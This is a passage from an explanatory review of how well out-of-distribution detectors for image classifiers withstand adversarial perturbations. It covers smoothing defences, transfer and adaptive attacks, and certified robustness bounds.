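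A system that cancels small movements may also hide the direction an attacker needs to search. If this were the main reason for AROS's results, perturbations made on other networks should do more damage than direct ones, but they did less. At 16/255, direct attacks reduced AUROC to 70.3%, while three kinds of transferred attack left it above 82%. However, all these figures come from AROS's developers, and a defence with such a large lead particularly needs an independent test.

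### Smoothing the score

Stoica and colleagues use smoothing, which needs no retraining. They add random noise to 25 copies of an input, compute an existing score on each, and take the median. Their detector, ROSS, also increases the final score if the copies' scores vary little and their median is already high. With fDBD as the underlying score, ROSS raised AUROC from 17.9% to 58.8% against perturbations of size 8/255.

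More noise costs more on unaltered images. With GEN, a score based on the entropy of the softmax output, the results were:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Unaltered | Altered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

The attacks in the main experiments targeted the underlying score, not ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also ran a brief adaptive test at 4/255, in which AUROC was about three points higher than under the ordinary attack. The adaptive search probably missed the most damaging perturbations, because an attacker who knows the whole defence can always use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong. Stoica and colleagues nevertheless take the result as support for their evaluation.

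PRO, from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), shifts each input to lower its score, which should reduce OOD scores more than in-distribution scores. Under the same attack at 8/255, PRO with fDBD reached only 19.6%.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can get an input past the detector. It covers every attack within that size, so those attacks need no adaptive test. The sensitivity bound gives a simple example. With the distance threshold above, B has to move 5.8 to pass, so the detector provably flags every version of B within 5.8/K of the original.

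To cover alterations of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR image, K must be below about 3.3. Two images of different classes less than 5.2 apart could then no longer both map to their class means, which are 17.3 apart. The network would lose some compactness or some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Certified detectors exist, including those in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) and *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2022). But none of the evaluations above provides a certificate for a collapse-based score.

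A certificate can also hold while the detector misses most OOD inputs, if it covers some other property. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a detector that updates itself on incoming data, and certifies its false alarm rate and the purity of the data it learns from. In a stress test that moved OOD features towards ID ones, both guarantees held at every strength, but the share of OOD inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.
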